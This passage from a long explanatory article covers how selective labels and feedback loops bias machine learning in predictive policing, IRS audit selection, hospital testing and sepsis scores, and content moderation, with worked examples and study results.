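Ensign and colleagues set the starting number of balls equal to the recorded incidents and ran the urn for 1,000 days, with each ball having a 1% chance of disappearing each day. With discoveries alone, the top district's share of patrols moved towards 100%. Its correct share was 56.7% against the second-ranked district and 61.0% against the random one. When reports and discoveries had equal weight, the shares were still wrong, but the errors were much smaller. By the formula above, the top district's shares would be about 60% and 66%. With the correction,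 the shares approached the correct values in every comparison.

The team then tested PredPol's own method, which treats crimes like earthquakes that set off aftershocks. Its predicted rate for district r at time t is

$$\lambda_r(t)=\mu_r+\sum_{t_i<t}\theta\,\omega\,e^{-\omega(t-t_i)},$$

where $\mu_r$ is a background rate, each $t_i$ is the time of an earlier recorded crime in the district, θ is the size of the aftershock effect and ω is how quickly it fades. The program retrained each day on the previous 180 days of records. Over 300 simulated years, its predictions varied widely and did not settle at the correct rates, and adding reports did not seem to solve the problem. When the researchers filtered the discoveries before passing them to the program, its predictions moved around the correct rates, though they were still noisy.

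A department could apply this filter without access to the program's code. But the simulation generated its own discoveries and reports at the estimated rates of drug use, so the result doesn't show that PredPol caused a runaway loop in any real city. It also doesn't show that the filter would work where officers or residents notice crime more readily in some districts than in others.

### Random audits at the IRS

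An agency can choose some inspections at random, much as Monedo approved some loans at random, instead of correcting its records afterwards. The IRS does this through its National Research Program. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), who worked with the IRS, report in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* that the programme conducts about 15,000 research audits a year. The IRS groups taxpayers by income and the tax credits they claim, then selects returns at random within each group and weights the results to represent all taxpayers.

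Operational IRS audits target suspected underreporting and usually examine only a few issues, while research audits check almost every line of a return. The IRS trains one of its main selection models, the Discriminant Function (DIF), only on research audits, which include people whom nobody suspected. The taxpayers DIF selects this year therefore don't determine next year's training data.

The research audits also help the IRS estimate the tax gap, the difference between what taxpayers owe and what they pay on time. The IRS projects a gap of $696 billion for tax year 2022, including $539 billion of underreporting on returns filed on time.

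Examiners miss some income even in random audits, and random selection can't correct for errors that every examiner makes. The IRS estimates how much more the best examiner would have found and adjusts its results to include it. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Tax Gap* (2024), this adjustment raised estimated underreporting of individual income tax for 2014–2016 from $145 billion to $278 billion.

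### Can targeted audits also measure the tax gap?

Separate research audits bring in less money than targeted ones, so Henderson and colleagues asked whether one set of audits could serve both research and revenue collection. They treated the returns in research audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population of taxpayers, since the result for every return was already known. Each year, a simulated tax authority could audit 600 of more than 10,000 returns. It chose returns at random for the first two years, then used earlier audit results, which arrived after a one-year delay, to guide its choices.

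A greedy policy audits the 600 returns with the highest predicted underreporting. To estimate the average for everyone, it applies its model's predictions to the returns it did not audit. A second policy reserves 10% of audits for random selection. A third, Adaptive Bin Sampling, gives riskier returns a higher chance of selection. The table shows the average results of 20 runs:

| Selection policy and estimate | Underreported tax found | Bias in estimated average | Spread of estimates (standard deviation) | Audits that found under $200 |
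|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Greedy, model estimate | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| 10% random, model estimate | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| 10% random, estimate from random audits only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, higher revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, lower spread | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

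Greedy selection raised the most revenue, although its lead over the other targeted policies was within the margin of error, but its estimate for the whole population had a bias of 16.4%. Making 10% of the audits random cut that bias by more than half and reduced revenue by only about 5%.

Greedy selection may have done so well because its feedback loop was only partial. It had two years of random audits to learn from, and its predictions were inaccurate enough that it often audited returns a random sample might have included. A tax authority that has records only of targeted audits might do worse. Henderson and colleagues also tried a common exploration policy, which favours returns with uncertain predictions. It found $42.4 million but still had a bias of 15.3%, so it was not a substitute for random audits.

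### How Adaptive Bin Sampling works

Adaptive Bin Sampling starts with a model's prediction $\hat r_i$ of how much tax each return i underreports. It turns each prediction into a positive score, for instance

$$\hat\rho_i=e^{\alpha \hat r_i},$$

where a larger α concentrates audits on the riskiest returns and an α near zero makes selection almost random. It then sorts returns with similar scores into bins. To choose an audit, it picks a bin with a probability proportional to the bin's average score, and then picks a return at random from that bin. The tax authority can also choose to audit a fixed number of the highest-risk returns with certainty.

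Suppose there are three bins of 100 returns with average scores of 1, 3 and 6, and the authority can afford 20 audits. The bins get 10%, 30% and 60% of the draws:

| Bin | Expected audits | Returns each audit represents | Average underreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 2 | 50 | $100 |
| Medium risk | 6 | 16.7 | $500 |
| High risk | 12 | 8.3 | $2,000 |

On average, the 20 audits find $27,200, compared with about $17,300 for 20 random ones. When each audit is weighted by the number of returns it represents, the estimated total for all 300 returns averages $260,000, the true total. The estimate stays correct on average even if the model ranks returns badly, because the weights depend only on the known chances of selection. A bad ranking only reduces revenue and makes the estimate less precise.

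A few low-risk audits can have a large effect on the estimate. If one of the two audits in the low-risk bin finds $1,000, that audit adds $50,000 to the estimate. To limit this, the authority can set a minimum audit probability for every bin, which makes the estimate steadier but reduces revenue.

This explains the large spread in the results from IRS data. The typical error, counting both bias and spread, is roughly 25% for the steadier version of Adaptive Bin Sampling, 19% for greedy selection and 10% for the model estimate with some random audits. The last method is therefore the best choice for someone who needs a single estimate from 600 audits, despite its bias.

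Henderson and colleagues nevertheless consider estimates unacceptable for many government uses unless they are guaranteed to be unbiased. Federal guidance in 2018 called for "statistically valid" estimates of improper payments, and the IRS treats unbiasedness as a priority. An unbiased method is also preferable in practice because four times as many audits would cut the spread of its estimates by about half, and its errors would tend to cancel out over several years. A biased estimate could be wrong in the same direction every year.

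### The cost to people who paid correctly

More than half of the random audits in the simulation found less than $200. In a year with 600 audits, random selection would put about 319 people through an audit that finds almost nothing, compared with about 219 under greedy selection. Research audits can be especially burdensome because they examine nearly the whole return. Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that audits that find nothing can also affect how well people comply later.

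Mixing random and targeted selection reduces this burden but can't eliminate it. The policies that found more tax also tended to choose people with higher incomes. The simulation did not model whether audits deter other people from cheating, so it can't show which policy would collect the most tax overall.

In *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) describes a pilot of a new IRS model for selecting audits. The model found more tax per hour of work but also led to more audits that ended with no change to the tax return. As of the report, the IRS hadn't decided whether to use it.

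### Testing a racial gap in audit rates

Random audits can also help explain why targeted audits fall more heavily on one group. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The study used about 148 million returns for tax year 2014 and 780,000 operational audits.

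The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from their name and neighbourhood. They then estimated the gap in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers in two ways, first by using these probabilities as weights and then by measuring how steeply audit rates rose with them. The true gap lies between the two estimates if race and estimated race are each related to audits in the same direction after accounting for the other. North Carolina voter records, which include many people's self-reported race, supported this condition.

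This part of the study didn't need random audits, because the IRS knows whom it audited. But it doesn't know how much tax the others underreported, so its operational records can't show whether differences in underreporting explain the gap. For this, Elzayn and colleagues used 71,878 research audits from 2010 to 2014. For taxpayers of race r who underreport an amount k, Bayes' rule gives the audit rate as

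$$P(\text{audit}\mid r,k)=\frac{P(k\mid \text{audit},r)\;P(\text{audit}\mid r)}{P(k\mid r)}.$$

The numerator comes from operational audits. The denominator is the share of all taxpayers in the group who underreport that amount, which comes from research audits. Suppose the IRS audits 3% of a group, 20% of those audits find underreporting in a certain range, and research audits show that 15% of the whole group is in that range. The audit rate for taxpayers in that range is then 20% × 3% / 15%, or 4%.

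The researchers focused on people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports low- and middle-income workers, because most of the gap arose among them. Black claimants faced higher audit rates than other claimants at every level of underreporting. The team then used the research audits to simulate other ways of choosing the same number of claimants:

| Who gets audited | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
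|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Highest actual underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Highest predicted underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Highest actual overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Highest predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |

The gap reverses when the aim is to find the most underreported tax of any kind, but returns when the aim is to find overclaimed refundable credits, which can be paid even to someone who owes no tax. Black claimants more often listed a child who didn't meet the legal requirements, while the claimants who hid the most business income were disproportionately not Black. The IRS keeps its selection methods confidential, but according to public documents, its main programme for auditing these claimants looks for overclaimed credits. The simulated version of that programme produced a similar gap.

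Changing the aim would raise the share of audited claimants who have substantial business income from 3% to 93%. Auditing one of them costs about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants, so the IRS might have to audit fewer claimants unless it got more money.

### A smaller research programme

The IRS now has much less random data for this kind of analysis. GAO's *Tax Gap* gives the following sizes for the research sample:

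| Tax year | Approximate returns in the research sample |
|---|---|
| 2007–2014 | 12,500–14,200 a year |
| 2015 | 14,200 |
| 2016 | 3,400 |
| 2017 and 2018 | 4,000 a year |
| 2019 | 8,000 |
| 2020 | 1,500 |
| 2021 | 4,000 |

IRS officials told GAO that they expected the sample to stay at 4,000 returns. In 2019 the agency tested a new sample design alongside the old one, and it has used only the new one since. An AI model scores every return by its risk of underreporting and the amount of tax at stake. The IRS then selects 1,500 returns at random from groups designed to reveal new kinds of noncompliance, and every return has some chance of selection. It chooses the other 2,500 because they are likely to produce large tax changes.

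Only the 1,500 returns are a random sample of the whole population. All else equal, their margin of error is about three times as wide as that of a sample of 14,000, although better grouping may recover some of the lost precision. The new design also includes fewer than 500 returns a year that claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, down from more than 2,500, so the analysis of racial disparities would be harder to repeat.

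According to GAO, by August 2025 the IRS had documented how the new sampling works but had not finished its plan for evaluating it. Other priorities had kept work on a process for validating the models on hold since at least May. Barry Johnson, the programme's former head, wrote in 2026 that the research programme he set up is still in force. But he explains in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the IRS has delayed the tax-gap update due in autumn 2025, and that the existing projections still rely on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016.

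The agency also has fewer people. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the IRS research division lost 63 employees who had worked on AI. Examination and collection staff fell from 27,217 at the end of fiscal 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*. The IRS started about 30% fewer audits of individuals in fiscal 2025, and audit revenue fell from roughly $10 billion to $6.5 billion, according to The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026). These cuts make each research audit more costly in lost revenue, because an examiner working on a randomly chosen return can't work on a suspicious one.

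With fewer random audits, the IRS has more reason to learn from targeted ones, and it is exploring ways to combine the two in its tax-gap estimates. Henderson and colleagues found that adding targeted audits to the training data improved the selection of returns to audit. But weighting targeted audits correctly requires knowing each return's chance of selection, which is difficult when examiners and several confidential programmes all influence the choice.

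Some newer IRS models look for unusual patterns in tax returns without using any audit results. This prevents past audits from biasing their training data, but an unusual return may still be honest. TIGTA recommends using audit results to improve these models, and suggests that a model stop flagging an issue if audits of it consistently produce no extra tax. If examiners then stopped checking that issue, the IRS would need random audits to discover that taxpayers had started to exploit it.

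## Hospital tests: results that exist only for tested patients

A hospital can't perform cardiac catheterization on randomly chosen patients the way a tax authority can audit people at random. Doctors order invasive tests like this one for patients they are worried about. Here D = 1 means that a doctor orders the test, and Y\* = 1 means that the test would find disease.

Medical researchers have known this problem for decades as verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) cites Colin Begg and Robert Greenes's 1983 analysis of studies that measure one test's accuracy against a definitive test that only some patients receive.

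Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. A cheap test flags 80 of them, along with 90 of the 900 healthy patients. Doctors send all 170 flagged patients for the definitive test, but only a tenth of the other 830. That tenth contains 2 sick patients and 81 healthy ones.

| | True figure | Figure from patients with a definitive result |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients whom the cheap test flags | 80% | 80 of 82 (98%) |
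| Healthy patients whom it clears | 90% | 81 of 171 (47%) |

The cheap test looks much better at detecting disease than it is, and much worse at identifying healthy people. Counting each unflagged patient in the results ten times (inverse probability weighting) recovers the true figures for both, provided the doctors chose that tenth of unflagged patients without using other signs of disease.

Some medical datasets compound the problem by recording every untested patient as healthy. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) calls this disparate censorship when doctors test some groups less than others. If 10% of men and 10% of women have a disease, but doctors test a random 80% of the men and 40% of the women, the recorded rates are 8% and 4%. A model trained on these records would estimate women's risk as half of men's. Chang and Wiens replace the assumed negatives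 with the model's own estimates and retrain repeatedly, which narrowed such gaps in simulations and in a sepsis task. Their method assumes that doctors use no information about the disease that is missing from the data.

### Too many heart tests and too few

Hospitals have one advantage over bail courts, because a blocked artery that nobody tests for may later cause a heart attack, which will often appear in the patient's records. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) used such events to judge testing decisions across 246,265 emergency visits to a large US hospital between 2010 and 2015.

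Doctors there ordered a stress test or a cardiac catheterization after 2.9% of visits. In catheterization, the definitive test, a cardiologist injects dye into the coronary arteries and looks for a blockage on an X-ray. The researchers counted a test as positive if the patient then had a stent or bypass surgery, which happened after 14.6% of tests. They trained a model to predict positive tests from 16,405 facts available when the patient arrived, then used it on patients it had not been trained on to find groups whom doctors might be testing too much or too little.

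Over-testing is easier to establish than under-testing because tested patients have results on record. In the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, tests led to so little treatment that they cost about $1.35 million for each year of life gained. In the riskiest fifth, the cost was about $46,000. Groups where the cost exceeded $150,000 accounted for 62% of the tests, although the overall average of $89,714 looks acceptable. Information that only the doctors had can't justify those tests, because few of the patients turned out to need treatment. The dollar figures depend on the assumption, taken from clinical trials, that treatment reduces the harm from a blockage by a quarter.

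Measuring under-testing requires results from untested patients, which don't exist. Doctors tested only 38.3% of patients whose predicted risk matched that of the riskiest fifth of tested patients. If the model had been right about the rest, testing them would have found 2,738 more blockages in a sample where doctors had found 266. The researchers consider this implausible. They attribute part of the overestimate to the model's lack of electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity and which doctors often check before ordering further tests. Among patients whose ECGs were available, adding them lowered the predicted risk for 97.5%, including all of the highest-risk untested patients.

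Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore looked at what happened to untested patients over the next 30 days instead of filling in their missing test results. They counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and newly diagnosed heart damage, which should have been rare if doctors had good reasons to skip the tests. These events occurred in 1.1% of all untested patients, below the 2% threshold for considering a test under common clinical rules. But they occurred in 8.3% of untested patients in the two highest of ten risk bands, who made up 0.9% of the untested group.

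Those patients were clearly at high risk, but a doctor might have recognised the danger and judged them too frail for treatment. To address this, the researchers looked at two cheap tests, the ECG and a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Doctors order these whenever they suspect a heart problem, even in patients who couldn't have surgery, so when a patient didn't get one, the doctor doesn't seem to have suspected a problem. Among high-risk patients, 4.3% of those who got no ECG had an adverse event, as did 6.6% of those who got no troponin test.

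### What a busier testing shift does

The study's other evidence resembles the comparison of lenient and strict bail judges. Some shifts test more patients than others because they have different staff. Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared patients by the testing rate of the other patients on their shift, adjusting for the date, weekday and hour. More testing had no detectable effect on the average patient's health. But among patients in the highest-risk fifth, arriving on one of the highest-testing shifts rather than one of the lowest reduced deaths over the next year by about 2.5 percentage points, or a third.

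The direction of that result is more plausible than its size. In one comparison, the highest-testing shifts tested 19.9% of these patients and the lowest 16.8%. If three extra tests per hundred patients prevented two or three deaths, almost every extra test would have saved a life. Another estimate in the study shows larger differences in testing rates between shifts, which makes the implied effect per test less extreme. Staff who order more tests may also take better care of high-risk patients in other ways, although the lack of any benefit for low-risk patients is evidence against a general difference in care.

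By a cautious estimate, the tests that patients should have had but didn't equal 15.6% of the number performed. This estimate counts only the highest-risk group and assumes that every shift could test at the rate of the top quarter of shifts. A second estimate is 99.5%, but it assumes that tests would be as cost-effective for untested patients as for tested patients with the same predicted risk, and the ECG results suggest that they wouldn't be. The researchers found both errors again in national Medicare records, which lack shift times and laboratory results. About 53% of tests in those records looked wasteful, and the missing tests amounted to at least 18% of those performed.

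Doctors seem to make these errors partly because they consider too few facts. A model with 49 variables best predicted whom doctors would test, while one with 224 best predicted who had a blockage. Doctors also gave too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain. These errors make it risky to cut testing across the board, because low-testing shifts skipped high-risk patients as well as low-risk ones.

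### When a normal ECG looks dangerous

Schubert and colleagues explain that a model trained directly on ECGs can rank untested patients in reverse order of risk. This happens when some forms of the disease don't show on an ECG and doctors find them through other signs.

In an invented example, 1,000 patients have normal-looking ECGs and 1,000 have worrying ones. In each group, 100 patients have a form of the disease that an ECG can't show. Doctors test 80% of patients with worrying ECGs, whatever their other symptoms. Among patients with normal-looking ECGs, doctors test 90% of those with the invisible form, who have severe symptoms, and 5% of the rest.

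| | Normal-looking ECG | Worrying ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Disease the ECG can't show | 100 | 100 |
| Disease the ECG can show | 20 | 200 |
| Patients tested | 135 | 800 |
| Disease among tested patients | 91 (67%) | 240 (30%) |
| Disease among untested patients | 29 of 865 (3%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |

A model trained on tested patients learns that a normal ECG means high risk. This is accurate for tested patients, because doctors tested someone with a normal ECG only if something else was badly wrong. The prediction is wrong for untested patients, among whom a normal ECG means lower risk.

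In symbols, let V = 1 mean that a patient has the invisible form, and let π be its share of all patients. Then among tested patients with ECG x, the odds of the invisible form are

$$\frac{P(V=1\mid x,D=1)}{P(V=0\mid x,D=1)}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{P(D=1\mid x,V=1)}{P(D=1\mid x,V=0)}.$$

For the normal ECGs above, the odds are 1/9 × 0.90/0.05 = 2, compared with 1/9 in the whole population. The ECG contains no information about the invisible form, but the testing decision makes it look as if it does.

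In one simulation, 70% of cases were invisible and doctors tested selectively. A model that was perfectly accurate for tested patients had an AUROC of 0.38 among the untested, which is worse than guessing. Weighting by the chance of being tested given the ECG did not change this AUROC. Weighting that also used the doctors' other information raised it to 0.64, as did training only on the visible form.

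The researchers then fine-tuned three existing ECG models on 2,437 emergency visits that led to catheterization. The models predicted stents and bypasses well, with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.77. Among 65,854 visits without a catheterization or stress test, the same models predicted major cardiac events or death within 30 days with AUROCs of only 0.38 to 0.48, below the 0.5 expected from chance.

They also trained models on separate diagnoses, using patients in Chongqing, China, all of whom had had their arteries examined. These are the results for the untested US patients:

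| Diagnosis used for training | AUROC among untested patients |
|---|---|
| Heart attack from a fully or almost fully blocked artery | 0.71 |
| Heart attack with the classic ECG sign (STEMI) | 0.69 |
| Heart attack without that sign (NSTEMI) | 0.68 |
| Unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal | 0.31 |
| STEMI, NSTEMI or unstable angina | 0.52 |

The pattern fits the theory, but it has other possible causes. No Chongqing patient labelled with unstable angina was also labelled with either kind of heart attack, so the angina model would have scored typical heart-attack ECGs low even if doctors had tested everyone. In the US data, doctors may not have given an invasive test to some very sick patients who were too frail for it, and those patients would be likely to have both abnormal ECGs and bad outcomes. The simulation shows that selective testing can reverse a ranking, but the hospital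 data don't establish how much of the reversal seen in hospitals it caused.

The heart-attack model that Mullainathan and Obermeyer used identified high-risk untested patients, probably in part because they had also given it predictions of adverse events, learned from untested patients. A hospital with follow-up records can do the same, or at least check a new model against those records before using it on people whom doctors wouldn't have tested.

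### Knowing how common a disease is

Some diseases develop too slowly for a 30-day follow-up to detect. In *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024) instead use what doctors and health agencies already know. They studied 54,746 women aged 45 or under in the UK Biobank, a large volunteer research study. About 51% had a mammogram over ten years, and 3% of those women were diagnosed with breast cancer.

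Without further information, the cancer rate among untested women could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the share of all the women with cancer could lie anywhere from 1.5% to about 50%. But cancer statistics put that share at about 2%. Tested women account for roughly 1.5 points of it, so the other half a point must come from untested women, which means about 1 in 100 of them had cancer.

The answer is sensitive to that number. If the true prevalence among these volunteers were 1.8% instead of 2%, the rate among untested women would be nearly halved. Nor does prevalence show which untested women are at risk. For that, Balachandar and colleagues model the disease and the decision to test together:

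$$r=\beta^\top X+U,\qquad P(Y^*=1)=\sigma(r),\qquad P(D=1)=\sigma(\alpha r+\delta^\top X),$$

where σ, the same function as in the lending example, turns a risk score into a probability. The number α measures how strongly testing follows risk, and δ measures how much each recorded feature affects testing for other reasons. The model is a relative of Heckman's correction in lending, and it has the same weakness. If nothing limits δ, many combinations of private information and testing habits fit the records almost equally well.

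The second piece of outside knowledge, the expertise constraint, sets δ to zero for some features. Height, for example, may affect the risk of breast cancer, but there is no obvious reason for it to affect who gets a mammogram except through that risk. If taller women get more mammograms, the model can use the difference as evidence of how closely testing follows risk. The researchers left δ free for age, genetic risk, race and deprivation, since screening rules or unequal access could make these affect testing independently of risk. They applied the constraint to earlier biopsies, which is more doubtful because a clinic may schedule regular mammograms for anyone who has had a biopsy.

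Balachandar and colleagues prove that fixing one unknown in such a model can't, on average, make the others less certain. In 200 simulated datasets, each constraint generally brought the estimates closer to their true values, but the expertise constraint didn't improve the estimated importance of private information.

On the real data, tested women in the highest-risk fifth had cancer 3.3 times as often as those in the lowest (6.0% against 1.8%). Among untested women who returned for a later visit, the rates were 4.1% and 1.6%. The AUROC was 0.63 in both groups, which is modest but close to that of established breast cancer models. Women whom the model estimated to have high unrecorded risk were also twice as likely to have a family history of breast cancer, which the researchers had kept out of the data.

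Without the prevalence figure, the model's estimate of cancer risk rose and then fell with age, which contradicts well-established medical evidence. UK clinics don't routinely screen women under 50, so the younger women who had mammograms were unusually likely to have a reason for one.

Sometimes neither follow-up nor public statistics can reveal the missing outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* covers 2,497 patients hospitalized after a cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, doctors withdrew or limited life support, or another complication was fatal, so nobody could see whether they would have woken up. Three to five experts reviewed each case and estimated the chance of recovery. Models with similar accuracy on the known outcomes gave quite different probabilities for the patients whose outcomes were unknown, and moving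 the predictions closer to the experts' estimates generally made them less accurate on the known outcomes. The experts can't settle which model is right, because they may share the pessimism that led doctors to withdraw treatment.

### A good alert can make its model look bad

Once a hospital starts using a model, the model can affect which test results exist. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, consider a model that predicts whether a blood test will come back abnormal. When the predicted probability is close to 0 or 1, an alert suggests that the doctor cancel the order. Cancelling spares patients needless blood draws, but the cancelled tests are the ones the model would have predicted best.

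Suppose doctors order 1,000 tests and obey every alert:

| Predicted chance of an abnormal result | Orders | Would be abnormal | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 20 | Yes |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | No |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | No |
| 95% | 400 | 380 | Yes |

The model's AUROC is 0.94 across all 1,000 orders but 0.60 on the middle 200, the only ones for which the hospital sees results. Anyone comparing this year's figure with last year's would think the model had broken, even though it is making the same predictions as before.

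Corbin and colleagues measured the effect using models for three common tests (hematocrit, sodium and troponin I). They trained the models on Stanford records from 2015 to 2018, applied them to 10,000 orders of each test from 2020, and deleted the results of tests that alerts would have prevented. The measured AUROC fell by up to 20%. They suggest that a drop this large could lead a hospital to abandon a successful tool.

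In a separate simulation, where selection depended only on recorded features and favoured hard cases, AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.68 but calibration held, so about 30% of the cases with a predicted risk of 30% still had the event. This suggests that a hospital that sees AUROC fall while calibration stays the same should check which results are missing before concluding that the model has got worse.

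### Withholding a few alerts

The remedy is to withhold some alerts at random. If the hospital in the example withholds 5%, doctors carry out about 40 of the 800 tests that would have triggered an alert, and each result has a weight of 20 in the evaluation. Typically, 1 of the 20 low-risk results and 19 of the 20 high-risk results would be abnormal, and the weighted AUROC would return to 0.94.

Corbin and colleagues discard the results obtained when doctors ignore an alert, because those doctors may have seen something that is missing from the data. Randomly withholding alerts avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on unrecorded information, and the hospital knows exactly how often it withholds one.

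The team varied the certainty needed for an alert from 99% down to 51% while withholding 5% of alerts. They also varied the share withheld from 99% down to 1% while requiring 90% certainty. Across 1,000 runs at each setting, the weighted estimate was correct on average, but it became less stable as withholding became rare.

The invented hospital's estimates can be unstable if it withholds few alerts. If it withholds 1%, it gets about eight results, each counting 100 times. Although 5% of the model's confident predictions are wrong, there is a 66% chance that all eight results will match the predictions, which would make the estimated AUROC about 0.98. One mismatch would lower it to about 0.88. With 5% withheld, the standard error for the share of wrong predictions is still about 3 percentage points. A hospital with few orders would have to withhold more alerts or wait longer before drawing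 a conclusion.

Corbin and colleagues don't measure the harm to patients. In the example, withholding 5% of alerts means up to 40 extra blood draws per 1,000 orders, most of them unnecessary. About two of the 40 would produce a result that differs from the model's prediction, and those patients might benefit. The harm is small because a patient whose alert is withheld gets the test the doctor had already chosen. Withholding a sepsis alert could do more harm because it could delay treatment.

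### When treatment prevents the predicted event

A sepsis score also creates a different monitoring problem when it changes treatment. If a high score leads a doctor to give antibiotics and the patient stays well, the hospital records that outcome, but the score predicted Y\*, which here is the outcome without the extra treatment. The treatment hides Y\*, even though no field in the patient's record is empty.

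Monitoring only the untreated patients would miss many of the high-risk ones. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that such monitoring can still work if the hospital tracks the event rate at each score instead of an overall figure such as AUROC. Suppose that, among patients with a score of 30%, doctors treat those who look sickest, and 20% of the rest have the event. The gap between 30% and 20% may reflect the doctors' choices. If the rate later rises to 28% while doctors still choose whom to treat in the same way, the score has probably become less accurate. The method fails if doctors change how they choose, for instance by relying less on their own judgement as they come to trust the score.

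Retraining on the treated patients' outcomes is more dangerous. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, study a hospital that repeatedly replaces its score with one trained on the latest records. If $\rho_e$ is a patient's score after e updates, then

$$\rho_{e+1}=h(\rho_e),$$

where h gives the patient's risk after doctors have responded to the current score. Higher scores lead to more treatment and therefore to lower risk, so h slopes downwards.

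Suppose a patient's risk without treatment is 60%. In one hospital, doctors treat in proportion to the score, which lowers the patient's risk by half the score. In another, they treat only patients who score above 30%, and treatment cuts this patient's risk to 20%.

| Version of the score | Treatment in proportion to the score | Treatment above 30% |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 60% |
| Second | 30% | 20% |
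| Third | 45% | 60% |
| Fourth | 37.5% | 20% |
| Eventually | 40% | Alternates between 60% and 20% |

In the first hospital, the score settles at 40%, which correctly predicts the outcome when doctors use the score. Researchers who study performative prediction call such a model stable, as in lending. In the second hospital, every other version of the model predicts that the patient is safe, so the doctors stop the treatment that had made that true.

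Liley and colleagues prove the general result for smooth responses. The process could settle at exactly one score. If the slope of h at that score is −1 or steeper, successive scores end up alternating between two values, unless the first score happened to equal that score. The scores converge if treatment responds mildly enough to the score and risk responds mildly enough to treatment. The proof assumes perfect predictions, so a larger dataset or a better algorithm wouldn't prevent the alternation.

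Even a stable score can lead doctors to help the wrong people. Suppose the first patient's stable score is 40%, and a second patient's is 45%, a risk that no treatment can change. A doctor who goes by the scores and has time for only one patient would choose the second, who can't benefit.

### Is it fair to leave some patients unscored?

Liley and colleagues suggest several remedies, including keeping data from before the score came into use and recording each treatment in enough detail to model its effect. The simplest is a hold-out set, a group of patients for whom the hospital calculates no score. These patients receive ordinary care, and the hospital trains the next version of the score on their outcomes alone.

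Chislett, Aslett and colleagues argue in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) that a hold-out set, a group of patients left unscored, may be the only workable method in health systems that don't record why doctors intervened. But leaving patients unscored conflicts with a doctor's duty to use any information that could help them. A randomised trial usually avoids this conflict because doctors don't know which treatment is better. With an established score, they have good reason to think that leaving a patient unscored is worse, since otherwise they would have no reason to use the score.

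Suppose a score prevents 200 emergency admissions a year in a population of 100,000. Leaving 5% of patients unscored as a hold-out set would mean preventing about 10 fewer admissions. If retraining without a hold-out set made the score a quarter less effective, it would prevent 50 fewer. By this count, a hold-out set is worthwhile whenever its share of patients is smaller than the share of the benefit it protects. This comparison doesn't depend on how serious the event is, so the same reasoning would support leaving some sepsis patients unscored.

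Chislett and colleagues reject that conclusion. They contrast the Epic Sepsis Model, which updates hospital patients' risk every 15 minutes, with SPARRA, a Scottish score that family doctors can use to see who is at risk of an emergency admission within a year. A family doctor without a SPARRA score still has months to notice a problem. A patient whose sepsis alert is missed could die within hours and is too ill to consent. They consider a hold-out set potentially defensible for SPARRA but a gross violation of research ethics for the sepsis model. But they acknowledge that inaccurate scores do the most harm where the danger is greatest, so a hospital that rules out a hold-out set for sepsis has a serious problem when it needs to update the model.

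Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices, but those who agree may differ from other patients in ways that bias the next model. Another option is to choose whole clinics or regions at random and not score patients there. This would treat neighbours alike, but care would then depend on where people live, and a few unusual clinics could distort the data.

The objection to leaving patients unscored also holds only if the score helps them. A hospital may not know whether it does when first introducing it. Leaving a randomly chosen group unscored can then show whether the score improves care, and can also provide data for the next version. Researchers in Wales ran a similar trial, introducing an emergency-admission score to family practices in stages, in random order.

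## Content moderation: labels only for posts sent to human reviewers

Social media platforms have too many posts for people to check every one. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024; later retitled *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems*) cites Facebook's figures for spring 2023, which were about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month per reviewer.

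Platforms usually have a model score each post for harm. They remove posts that score above a high threshold, keep those below a lower one and send the rest to human moderators. The moderators decide whether those posts stay up, and their decisions also become training data for the next model. Here D = 1 means a moderator reviews the post, and Y\* = 1 means the post is harmful.

Suppose a platform keeps posts that score below 20% and removes those above 80%:

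| Kind of post | Posts a day | Model's score | Actually harmful | Platform's action | New labels a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults with a well-known slur | 300 | 95% | 95% | Removes | 0 |
| Friends teasing each other | 300 | 50% | 10% | Sends to moderators | 300 |
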